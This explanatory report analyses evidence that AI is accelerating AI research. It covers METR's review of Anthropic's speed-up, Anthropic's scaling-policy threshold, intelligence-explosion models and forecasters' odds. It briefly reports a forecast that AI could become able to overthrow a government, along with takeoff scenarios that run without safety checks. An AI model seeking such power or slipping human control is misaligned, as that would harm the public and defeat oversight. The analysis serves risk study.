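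The result also depends on which developers' past progress METR uses for comparison. When it included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated how good its models were, so part of the recent rise was catching up. Rivals may also tune their models more closely to the tests, which would make Anthropic's progress look smaller next to theirs than it is. Rodriguez reports that an economist, Karthik Tadepalli, checked the finding against public data, expecting to undermine it, but was convinced.

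The scores cover only well-specified tasks, which a computer or a language model can grade automatically. Kelvin Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report METR's warning that progress on messier work might not have sped up as much. This gap between narrow and broad capabilities matters most for inferring economic growth from the result, and less for the feedback loop, because a large part of AI research consists of well-specified tasks. Test scores can also miss progress. METR notes that growth in mathematics scores has not sped up much, even though AI has begun to help solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

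Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's co-founders, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that publishing what drives the speed-up would be commercially damaging and would show other developers how to go faster. He wrote that many of METR's conclusions match his own, and promised a report with the company's own analysis. Those are reasonable grounds for secrecy, but outsiders can't yet tell whether 80 per cent is a careful estimate or a guess that people happened to agree with. Some members of METR's team disagreed about the findings.

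The public evidence therefore supports an acceleration of roughly 1.4 times fairly well, but the case for a doubling depends on trusting METR's judgement of what it saw. If AI is the main cause, either figure undermines the premise that automating part of AI research leaves its speed unchanged. Erdil and Barnett's history still describes the effects of libraries and lab equipment, but not those of coding agents.

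### Anthropic's own threshold

Anthropic had a reason to care whether the figure was above or below two, because its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities, includes a threshold for dramatic acceleration due to AI. Ajeya Cotra (2026) summarises the July 2026 version in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Anthropic meets the threshold when it observes or expects progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and the plausible cause is AI automating research rather than faster growth in computing power or other inputs. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

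In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version, which METR read, was less definite. According to Markus Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated from the private figures that one of the company's leading indicators implied 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&amp;D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the factor-of-2 threshold.

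Anthropic's public estimates then rose. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the document on abilities and risks released with the model in September, and at about 1.7 times in the card for a Haiku model. In early November, Anthropic told investors in a filing for its planned share offering that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra read METR's assessment as showing that Anthropic had already met it. Rodriguez reports that Anthropic said the same in a later filing, based on both the current pace and what it expects from its next models, and that it was evaluating the implications.

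Part of this change comes from better models and part from the wording of the rule. A company that must act on what it expects will reach the threshold earlier than one that waits for a measurement. Admitting that AI is accelerating its research obliges Anthropic to spend more on security and monitoring, but may also attract investors. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz 2026), the first filing, of 26 October, makes "closing the loop" the core of the business plan. OpenAI says it is making strong progress towards its goal of a model that can advance AI research by March 2028.

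The threshold measures speed. A company can cross it with a loop that would die out the moment it stopped buying chips.

### What a doubling requires

Cotra argues that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more. Capability depends on both training computation and algorithms, so if computation keeps growing at its old rate, she estimates that algorithms would have to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before. Researchers also need computing power for experiments. If labour and experiments count equally, tripling the pace of discovery takes nine times the labour, because 9^0.5 = 3. Using a range of 2 to 3 for algorithms, Cotra gets a labour speed-up of 4 to 9 times.

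Faster discovery also uses up easy ideas faster, so the speed-up in labour has to keep growing to maintain the new pace. Cotra estimates that after several months it would need to be perhaps 10 times, though she thinks it could be much more or much less. She compares this to every researcher living through ten days for each calendar day, and notes that it is close to the 12 times that Anthropic's staff report.

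The agreement is limited evidence, because one number comes from a simple formula with guessed weights and the other from an informal poll. The September figures also give a reason for caution. If algorithmic efficiency used to triple each year while training computation grew about 4.5-fold, doubling the pace of capability gains without faster growth in computation would require improving efficiency about 40-fold a year. That is such a large increase that part of the rise in scores may have another source, such as more training on tasks like the ones in the tests.

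METR's findings affect the September calibration, which estimated that staff would have needed to become about ten times as productive over 16 index points, or about 15 per cent more productive per point, for the loop to sustain itself. Staff now report being 12 times as productive, but with models that are better than Opus 4.8. The gain is therefore spread over more than 16 points, and the average is probably still below the 15 per cent threshold. The latest step might be above it. Self-reported productivity doubled between Mythos 5 and the newer internal model, so the gain per point exceeded the threshold if the newer model is less than about five points better. If labour counts for only half of research effort, the newer model would have to be less than two or three points better. These estimates are no more reliable than the self-reports they are based on, but they suggest a stronger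 loop than the 9 per cent average does.

### Why a doubling can come from a loop that dies out

A loop below the threshold still multiplies whatever progress comes from outside it. Suppose new chips and staff would raise capability by 10 points in a year, and each gain leads to a further gain half as large. The total is 10 + 5 + 2.5 and so on, or 20 points. Progress has doubled, yet if the company stopped adding chips and staff, the effect would fade. In general, if r is 1, the pace eventually rises by a factor of

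1 ÷ (1 − loop strength)

A strength of 0.5 doubles the pace, and a strength of two thirds triples it. With the 0.56 from the September calibration, the pace would settle at about 2.3 times the old one. That calibration was therefore already compatible with a doubling, even though it put the loop well below the threshold.

How quickly progress accelerates depends on λ, which measures how well research divides among many workers. The next table applies the Jones model to the September figures, with r at 1 throughout. Staff and research chips triple each year, training computation grows 4.5-fold, and AI starts to contribute at the beginning of the first year. Each entry is the speed of capability progress relative to its speed before AI contributed.

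| Loop strength | λ | After one year | After two years | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.28 | 1 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 0.56 | 1 | 1.8 | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| 0.56 | 0.5 | 1.4 | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 2.1 | 6.3 | no limit |

After one year, a loop of 0.56 that divides its work perfectly looks almost the same as a loop at the threshold that divides it badly. Both fall well inside METR's range of 1.3 to 3. If Ord's figure of 1.4 is right, the first and third rows fit best, and they also diverge later. We cannot tell these cases apart from a year of data, even if every figure in METR's assessment is correct.

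The second year would distinguish these two cases much better. If the pace stays at about twice the old one through the autumn of 2027, the loop is probably below the threshold, and the extra speed depends on Anthropic continuing to add chips. If the pace is several times the old one by then, the loop is at or near the threshold. METR could not rule out that the acceleration was itself increasing.

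The cleanest test would be to stop adding chips and staff and see whether progress slowed, but no leading company is likely to do that. According to The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*, Anthropic has agreed to buy $475 billion of computing capacity over the next decade, most of it under contracts it cannot cancel. Mowshowitz puts the commitments at roughly $800 billion.

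## How takeoff forecasters answer the comparison

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level research ability to far beyond it. A year of test scores from one company can't show whether takeoff is coming, so forecasters build models of AI research and simulate what happens as AI takes over the work. Forethought has published one such model, and the AI Futures Project, a group led by Daniel Kokotajlo that wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, maintains another.

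Like economists, both groups accept that ideas get harder to find, but they take most of their numbers from AI and other software rather than from data on the whole economy.

### Davidson and Houlden's model

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, simulate an AI company that has just automated all its research. They assume that AI can replace each of the company's researchers with 30 equally able copies, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person, so the company gets 900 times as much thinking. After that, its stock of chips stays fixed, and it never pauses the work to understand it or check that it is safe.

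Their equations are the Jones model with two inputs to research:

software gained per year = a × (research input)^λ × S^(1−β)

research input = (thinking)^α × (experimental compute)^(1−α)

S is the level of AI software, and a is a constant. The amount of thinking rises in step with S, because AI does all of it. The exponent α is the weight of thinking in research. The second equation has an elasticity of substitution, σ, of exactly 1, so a shortage of compute slows research without ever setting a ceiling on its speed. Davidson and Houlden call this an important assumption. From these equations they work out how long each doubling of software takes:

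next doubling time = last doubling time × 2^(p × (1/r − 1))

Here p is λ × α, and r is λ × α ÷ β. This r already allows for the fixed stock of chips, so it is smaller than the r economists calculate for research in general. If thinking accounts for half of research, an economist's r of 1 becomes 0.5 in this model.

Davidson and Houlden choose a range for each main parameter and run the model many times with values drawn from those ranges:

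- AI speeds up software progress by 2 to 32 times at the start, with a median of 8. This comes from surveys of AI researchers, a list of things that automated researchers could do, and a simple calculation with the equations above.
- r is between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2. This comes from data on software.
- Software can improve by a factor of between a million and ten thousand trillion before it reaches its limits. Davidson and Houlden say that this range involves a fair amount of guesswork.

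As software approaches its limit, r falls steadily to zero, so even a strong explosion ends.

The median estimate of r is above 1, although the evidence on chess programs, computer vision and language models centres on about 1 before any allowance for fixed chips. Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025) explains that efficiency data miss part of the benefit of better training methods. A better method lets a company run the same AI with less compute, but it also lets the company train a smarter one, and smarter researchers are worth more than extra copies. Counting this raises the estimate a good deal, and the shortage of experimental compute lowers it again. Some increase for smarter AI is reasonable, but its size is a judgement, and without it the median would probably be below 1.

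The simulations give about a 60 per cent chance that software alone would produce at least three years of AI progress, at recent rates, in one year, and about a 20 per cent chance that it would produce ten. For comparison, it took three years to get from GPT-2 to the first ChatGPT, and another three to reach OpenAI's o3 model. Davidson and Houlden conclude that AI progress could easily be more than 3 times faster over a year and might be more than 10 times faster, but would not be 30 times faster without some radically new approach. They call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and put little faith in the exact numbers.

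The caution is justified because the odds depend directly on the ranges. Davidson and Houlden spread r evenly on a logarithmic scale from 0.4 to 3.6, and 58 per cent of that range is above 1, which almost entirely explains their estimate that progress will "probably (~60%)" keep accelerating after the initial jump. Halving both ends of the range would lower the chance to 27 per cent.

### Economy-wide numbers in the Forethought model

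The economy's r of 0.3 is below Davidson and Houlden's range, so none of their simulations use it, but their formula shows what would happen at that value.

Effective compute, which is training computation multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, has recently grown about tenfold a year. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of this growth to software, so software has been doubling roughly every seven months. An eightfold speed-up cuts that to about four weeks. The calculation also needs a value for p, and 0.3 fits the other numbers, because 900 times as much thinking then speeds up research by about 8 times (900^0.3 = 7.7). With software's limit near the middle of its range, the first year looks like this:

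| Values used | Initial speed-up | Doublings of software in the first year | Years of AI progress, at recent rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson and Houlden's medians (r = 1.2, σ = 1) | 8 | 13.4 | 4.0 |
| r = 0.5 (software evidence, halved for fixed chips) | 8 | 6.3 | 1.9 |
| r = 0.3 (US economy) | 8 | 4.3 | 1.3 |
| σ = 0.83 (ρ = −0.2) | 4 | 5.2 | 1.6 |
| σ = 0.7 (US manufacturing) | 2.5 | 3.3 | 1.0 |
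| r = 0.3 and σ = 0.7 | 2.5 | 2.3 | 0.7 |
| No automation | 1 | 1.7 | 0.5 |

With the economy's r, the company still gets a burst of progress, because r doesn't affect the initial speed-up. The first four doublings take about nine months in total. The fifth takes eight months, longer than a doubling took before AI did any of the research. If r is also halved to account for the fixed number of chips, the first year brings only 0.8 years of progress.

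With the manufacturing elasticity (σ = 0.7), even 900 times as much thinking raises research input only about 4.5 times, and duplicated work reduces the initial speed-up to about 2.5 times. Each doubling of software efficiency then takes roughly a fifth longer than the last. Software becomes ten times as efficient in the first year, but after about 21 months it is improving no faster than before automation. Erdil and Barnett expected a similar outcome when they used the same elasticity.

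These rows simplify a lot, particularly by leaving out Davidson's argument that better software makes experiments need less compute. But they show that, under the economy-wide estimates, a company would get a temporary boost instead of a software intelligence explosion, even with 900 times its present research labour.

### The AI Futures Project's model

Davidson and Houlden start their main simulation on the day when AI can do all the research. The AI Futures Project's model also covers the years before that. Its main input is effective compute, and it predicts when AI will pass a series of milestones:

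- An Automated Coder is AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
- A Superhuman AI Researcher is AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI.
- A Top-Expert-Dominating AI is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks and could automate all white-collar work.

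The key parameter is how much effective compute the first milestone requires. The group first set it using METR's time horizons, which measure the length of the tasks that AI can complete. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) explains that this method is weak because nobody knows what time horizon an Automated Coder would have, and because people disagree about whether horizons will grow faster and faster as effective compute rises. In August 2026 the group therefore added two other methods, one based on AI companies' revenue and one, which it prefers, based on how much AI speeds up software engineers.

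The second method extrapolates the speed-up minus one. The forecaster measures how long this excess takes to double and extends the trend until the speed-up reaches the level expected of an Automated Coder. For example, if AI makes engineers 1.5 times as fast, the excess is 0.5. After four doublings it would be 8, and engineers would work nine times as fast.

Another important parameter is research taste, the skill of choosing which ideas to pursue. People are still needed partly because they have better taste than AI, so when a Superhuman AI Researcher arrives depends on how quickly AI catches up.

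METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) tested which of the model's assumptions matter by building a stripped-down version, and the conclusions changed little. The two parameters that delayed the forecast most were how steeply returns to software research diminish and how slowly AI takes over research tasks as effective compute grows. Economists disagree about the same two things when they model automation in the whole economy. In METR's version, software becomes between a thousand and a hundred million times more efficient by 2035, a range that reflects how little anyone knows about these two parameters.

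### What the AI Futures group got wrong

The AI Futures Project has changed its forecasts several times in two years. Its *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) predicted full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's earlier model for *AI 2027* did. A large part of the delay came from lower estimates of how much AI would speed up research before it could do all the coding. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, because time horizons were doubling about every four months instead of every five and a half, as they had thought before.

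By August, Kokotajlo gave a 50 per cent chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, take METR's later assessment of Anthropic to mean that AI alone has made progress 1.7 times as fast, which puts Anthropic five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Even Kokotajlo's forecast, the most aggressive of the group's, had given less than a 4 per cent chance of a speed-up that large by November. If METR is right, the December model's lower estimates of early speed-ups look like a mistake.

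The group then forecast the Superhuman AI Researcher in several ways:

| Method | Predicted arrival |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the productivity gains that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in how much each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index speeds up research | July or December 2027 |
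| Run the full model, keeping only the runs that match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

All the authors now think a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows development. They give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI that can automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

The agreement between the methods is weaker evidence than it looks because most of them rely on Anthropic's data, so an error in measuring one company would affect several rows at once. The last row has a further problem. When an event happens that a model gave a chance of less than 4 per cent, the forecaster can keep the few runs that predicted it, or can suspect the model or the measurement. The surviving runs have extreme parameter values, so they also predict an extreme future. METR itself would not be surprised by a speed-up as low as 1.3. When Lifland and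 colleagues also required the runs to show a speed-up of only 1.2 in May 2026, the predicted date moved later, because the growth since then looked less steep.

### Other forecasters after November

Ajeya Cotra called METR's assessment the most important update on AI risk in the last couple of years. She reasons that if AI has already sped researchers up about tenfold, better AI will speed them up further, and each speed-up will bring the next one sooner. Extrapolating from this leads to superintelligence within a year. Cotra calls the extrapolation naive, and it leaves out the possibility that the feedback loop is too weak to continue without new chips.

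Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, according to Mowshowitz. Early in the year, Greenblatt's *My picture of the present in AI* put the speed-up of engineering work at OpenAI and Anthropic at about 1.6 times. When Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain from Claude Mythos Preview, he thought it very unlikely to be real. He wrote in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that if it were, his median for an Automated Coder would drop from four years away to about 1.3 years. Cotra estimates that doubling progress requires speeding up labour 4 to 9 times, so by Greenblatt's reasoning, anyone who accepts that estimate and METR's finding should expect an Automated Coder much sooner than he did in the spring.

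Eli Lifland's median for a Superhuman AI Researcher also moved from about 2030 to 2027, according to a quote in Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time*. Early in 2026, the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel thought superintelligence was most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) now expects AI at least as good as the best experts in every field by 2030, and perhaps in 2027. Mowshowitz reports in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* that Christiano, an AI safety researcher on OpenAI's board, gives a one in three chance that AI could be powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year if nobody slows down.

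Mowshowitz puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 per cent. He complains that much of the new alarm comes from people who ignored what Anthropic and OpenAI had already said about their own pace. He has a point, since Anthropic had published speed-ups of 1.5 and 1.7 before METR's assessment. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that most people in AI safety still expect the extreme dangers to be a few years away, not a few months.

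### The odds side by side

The best-known odds are for different questions. In a March 2025 note, Forethought estimates the chance that each of three feedback loops would keep progress accelerating, assuming that AI has already automated the relevant work and that no law or custom stands in the way. The chance is about 50 per cent for better software alone, 65 per cent for better chip designs and 80 per cent for building more chips.

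The chip figures rely more on economic data than the software figure does. For chip research, Forethought starts from an r of about 5. It reduces this to 3 because thinking makes up perhaps 60 per cent of the research, doubles it to 6 because more computing power also makes AI cleverer, then takes off a third because ideas will get harder to find. The resulting r of 4 stays well above 1 even after a further allowance for physical limits. For building chips, Forethought uses a standard argument about whole economies, that twice as many robots can build twice as many robots, and any improvement in robot design adds to this. The r values of the loops add up, so Forethought gives 75 per cent for software and chip design together and 90 per cent for all three.

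The long-run record of the wider economy helps the case for acceleration. Forethought points out that the human population took 1,100 years to double after the year 0, but only 40 years after 1960. Forecasters see diminishing returns if they look at the last century of American research, but acceleration if they look at the last two thousand years of population and technology.

| Forecaster | Date | Event | Chance |
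|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt | Early 2025 | A software-only explosion is feasible | About 50% |
| Forethought | March 2025 | The software loop keeps accelerating by itself | About 50% |
| Forethought | March 2025 | The chip-design loop does so | About 65% |
| Forethought | March 2025 | The chip-building loop does so | About 80% |
| Davidson and Houlden | August 2025 | Three years of progress in one, once AI does all the research | About 60% |
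| Experts in a METR pilot study | 2025 | AI progress three times as fast by 2029 | 20% |
| Superforecasters in the same study | 2025 | The same | 8% |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | AI that can do all white-collar work before 2028 | 35–65% |
| Christiano | November 2026 | AI able to overthrow the government within a year | 1 in 3 |
| Kokotajlo | November 2026 | An explosion that produces AI better than any expert before 2029 | Over 50% |
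| Erdil | November 2026 | The same | About 20% |

The rows from Forethought, from Davidson and Houlden, and from Greenblatt concern what would happen after automation, while the others also depend on when it happens. Someone who thought AI had a 40 per cent chance of automating research before 2029 could give the software loop a 50 per cent chance after automation, but an explosion before 2029 only 20 per cent. In METR's study, superforecasters, who have unusually good records of predicting events, gave less than half the experts' odds. Nobody has redone that study since METR found that the pace had doubled, so the two figures are weak evidence of what the same people would answer today.

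The last two rows come from a conversation that Patel hosted, *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026). Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. He and Kokotajlo agreed that their odds are not very far apart, and that even the lower odds justify serious planning.

### The sceptics' evidence and the CSET workshop

The technologist Ramez Naam put the sceptical case in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026). Two months later, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he compared the *AI 2027* scenario and extrapolations of METR's time horizons with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. He found that AI completes much shorter tasks in real research than in tests. Between June and October 2026, the length of real task that AI completed at OpenAI with 80 per cent success grew far more slowly than either forecast implied.

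This is good evidence against using time horizons to measure real work. It is weaker evidence against the latest forecasts, because the AI Futures group had already given time horizons less weight in August. Staff may also give better models harder and messier tasks, which would hide some of the improvement. But Naam's data show that the alarming forecasts rely mostly on Anthropic, which has not published figures as detailed as OpenAI's, while the reassuring ones rely on OpenAI and Google. Both could be true if the companies differ, or if AI speeds up research through many small tasks rather than a few long ones.

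A workshop that CSET held in July 2025 anticipated this kind of stalemate. For a day and a half, researchers from AI companies, universities, government and civil society discussed how far AI could automate AI research. CSET's report of January 2026 describes four pictures of the future that participants had in mind:

- Explosion: AI does more and more of the research, and the productivity gain grows from 20 per cent to tenfold, a hundredfold and beyond.
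- Fizzle: AI does more and more of the research, but each round of effort brings too little improvement to keep the process going.
- Amdahl's law: AI speeds up some activities, such as coding, while others that it cannot do hold back the whole.
- Expanding pie: whenever AI takes over some activities, progress turns out to need new contributions that only people can make.

Three of these correspond closely to parameter values in the models. An explosion requires a high r, a fizzle results from a low r, and Amdahl's law is a case of low substitutability. Davidson and Houlden's main model has no equivalent of the expanding pie because it starts when AI can do all the work, a point that would keep moving further into the future if the pie kept expanding.

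Participants also had ready explanations for evidence against their views. When AI struggled to use a mouse and keyboard, people who expected slow progress blamed a lack of general intelligence, while people who expected fast progress blamed the software connecting the AI to the computer. When AI took over more research tasks, optimists expected this to speed up the automation of the rest, while sceptics thought the first tasks were the easy ones. Participants still broadly agreed that an explosion is possible and that governments and companies should prepare for one.

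### The parameter that separates the camps

Economists' estimates of r explain little of the disagreement. Erdil's studies of software gave values around 1, not 0.3, and Davidson and Houlden start from much the same data. Davidson and Houlden do raise r to account for cleverer AI, but the table of swapped values suggests that this matters less than the choice of σ. Lowering r from 1.2 to 0.5 cuts the first year's progress from 4 years' worth to 1.9. Lowering σ from 1 to 0.7, the manufacturing value, cuts it to 1.0, and lowering σ only to 0.83, a mild limit that Davidson considers plausible, cuts it to 1.6.

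Most of the gap between Erdil and Davidson therefore comes from how well extra thinking can replace experimental compute. The choice of reference class matters most here, because Erdil and Barnett took their σ from factories. The two sides also differ over whether past gains in algorithms depended on ever larger training runs. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) grants that scale-dependent gains weaken the case for an explosion. But he guesses that AI companies measure progress every few months, too often for growth in scale to inflate the figures much, and he asks them to publish the data needed to check this.

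Kokotajlo expects AI to take over all of AI research in 2027, while Erdil's median for full automation is 2040. They differ mostly over how quickly AI will learn the remaining tasks, including the messy ones that tests leave out, and whether progress on coding is a good guide to progress on those tasks. No value of σ could produce a 13-year gap, because σ mainly affects how much faster research goes as AI does more of it.
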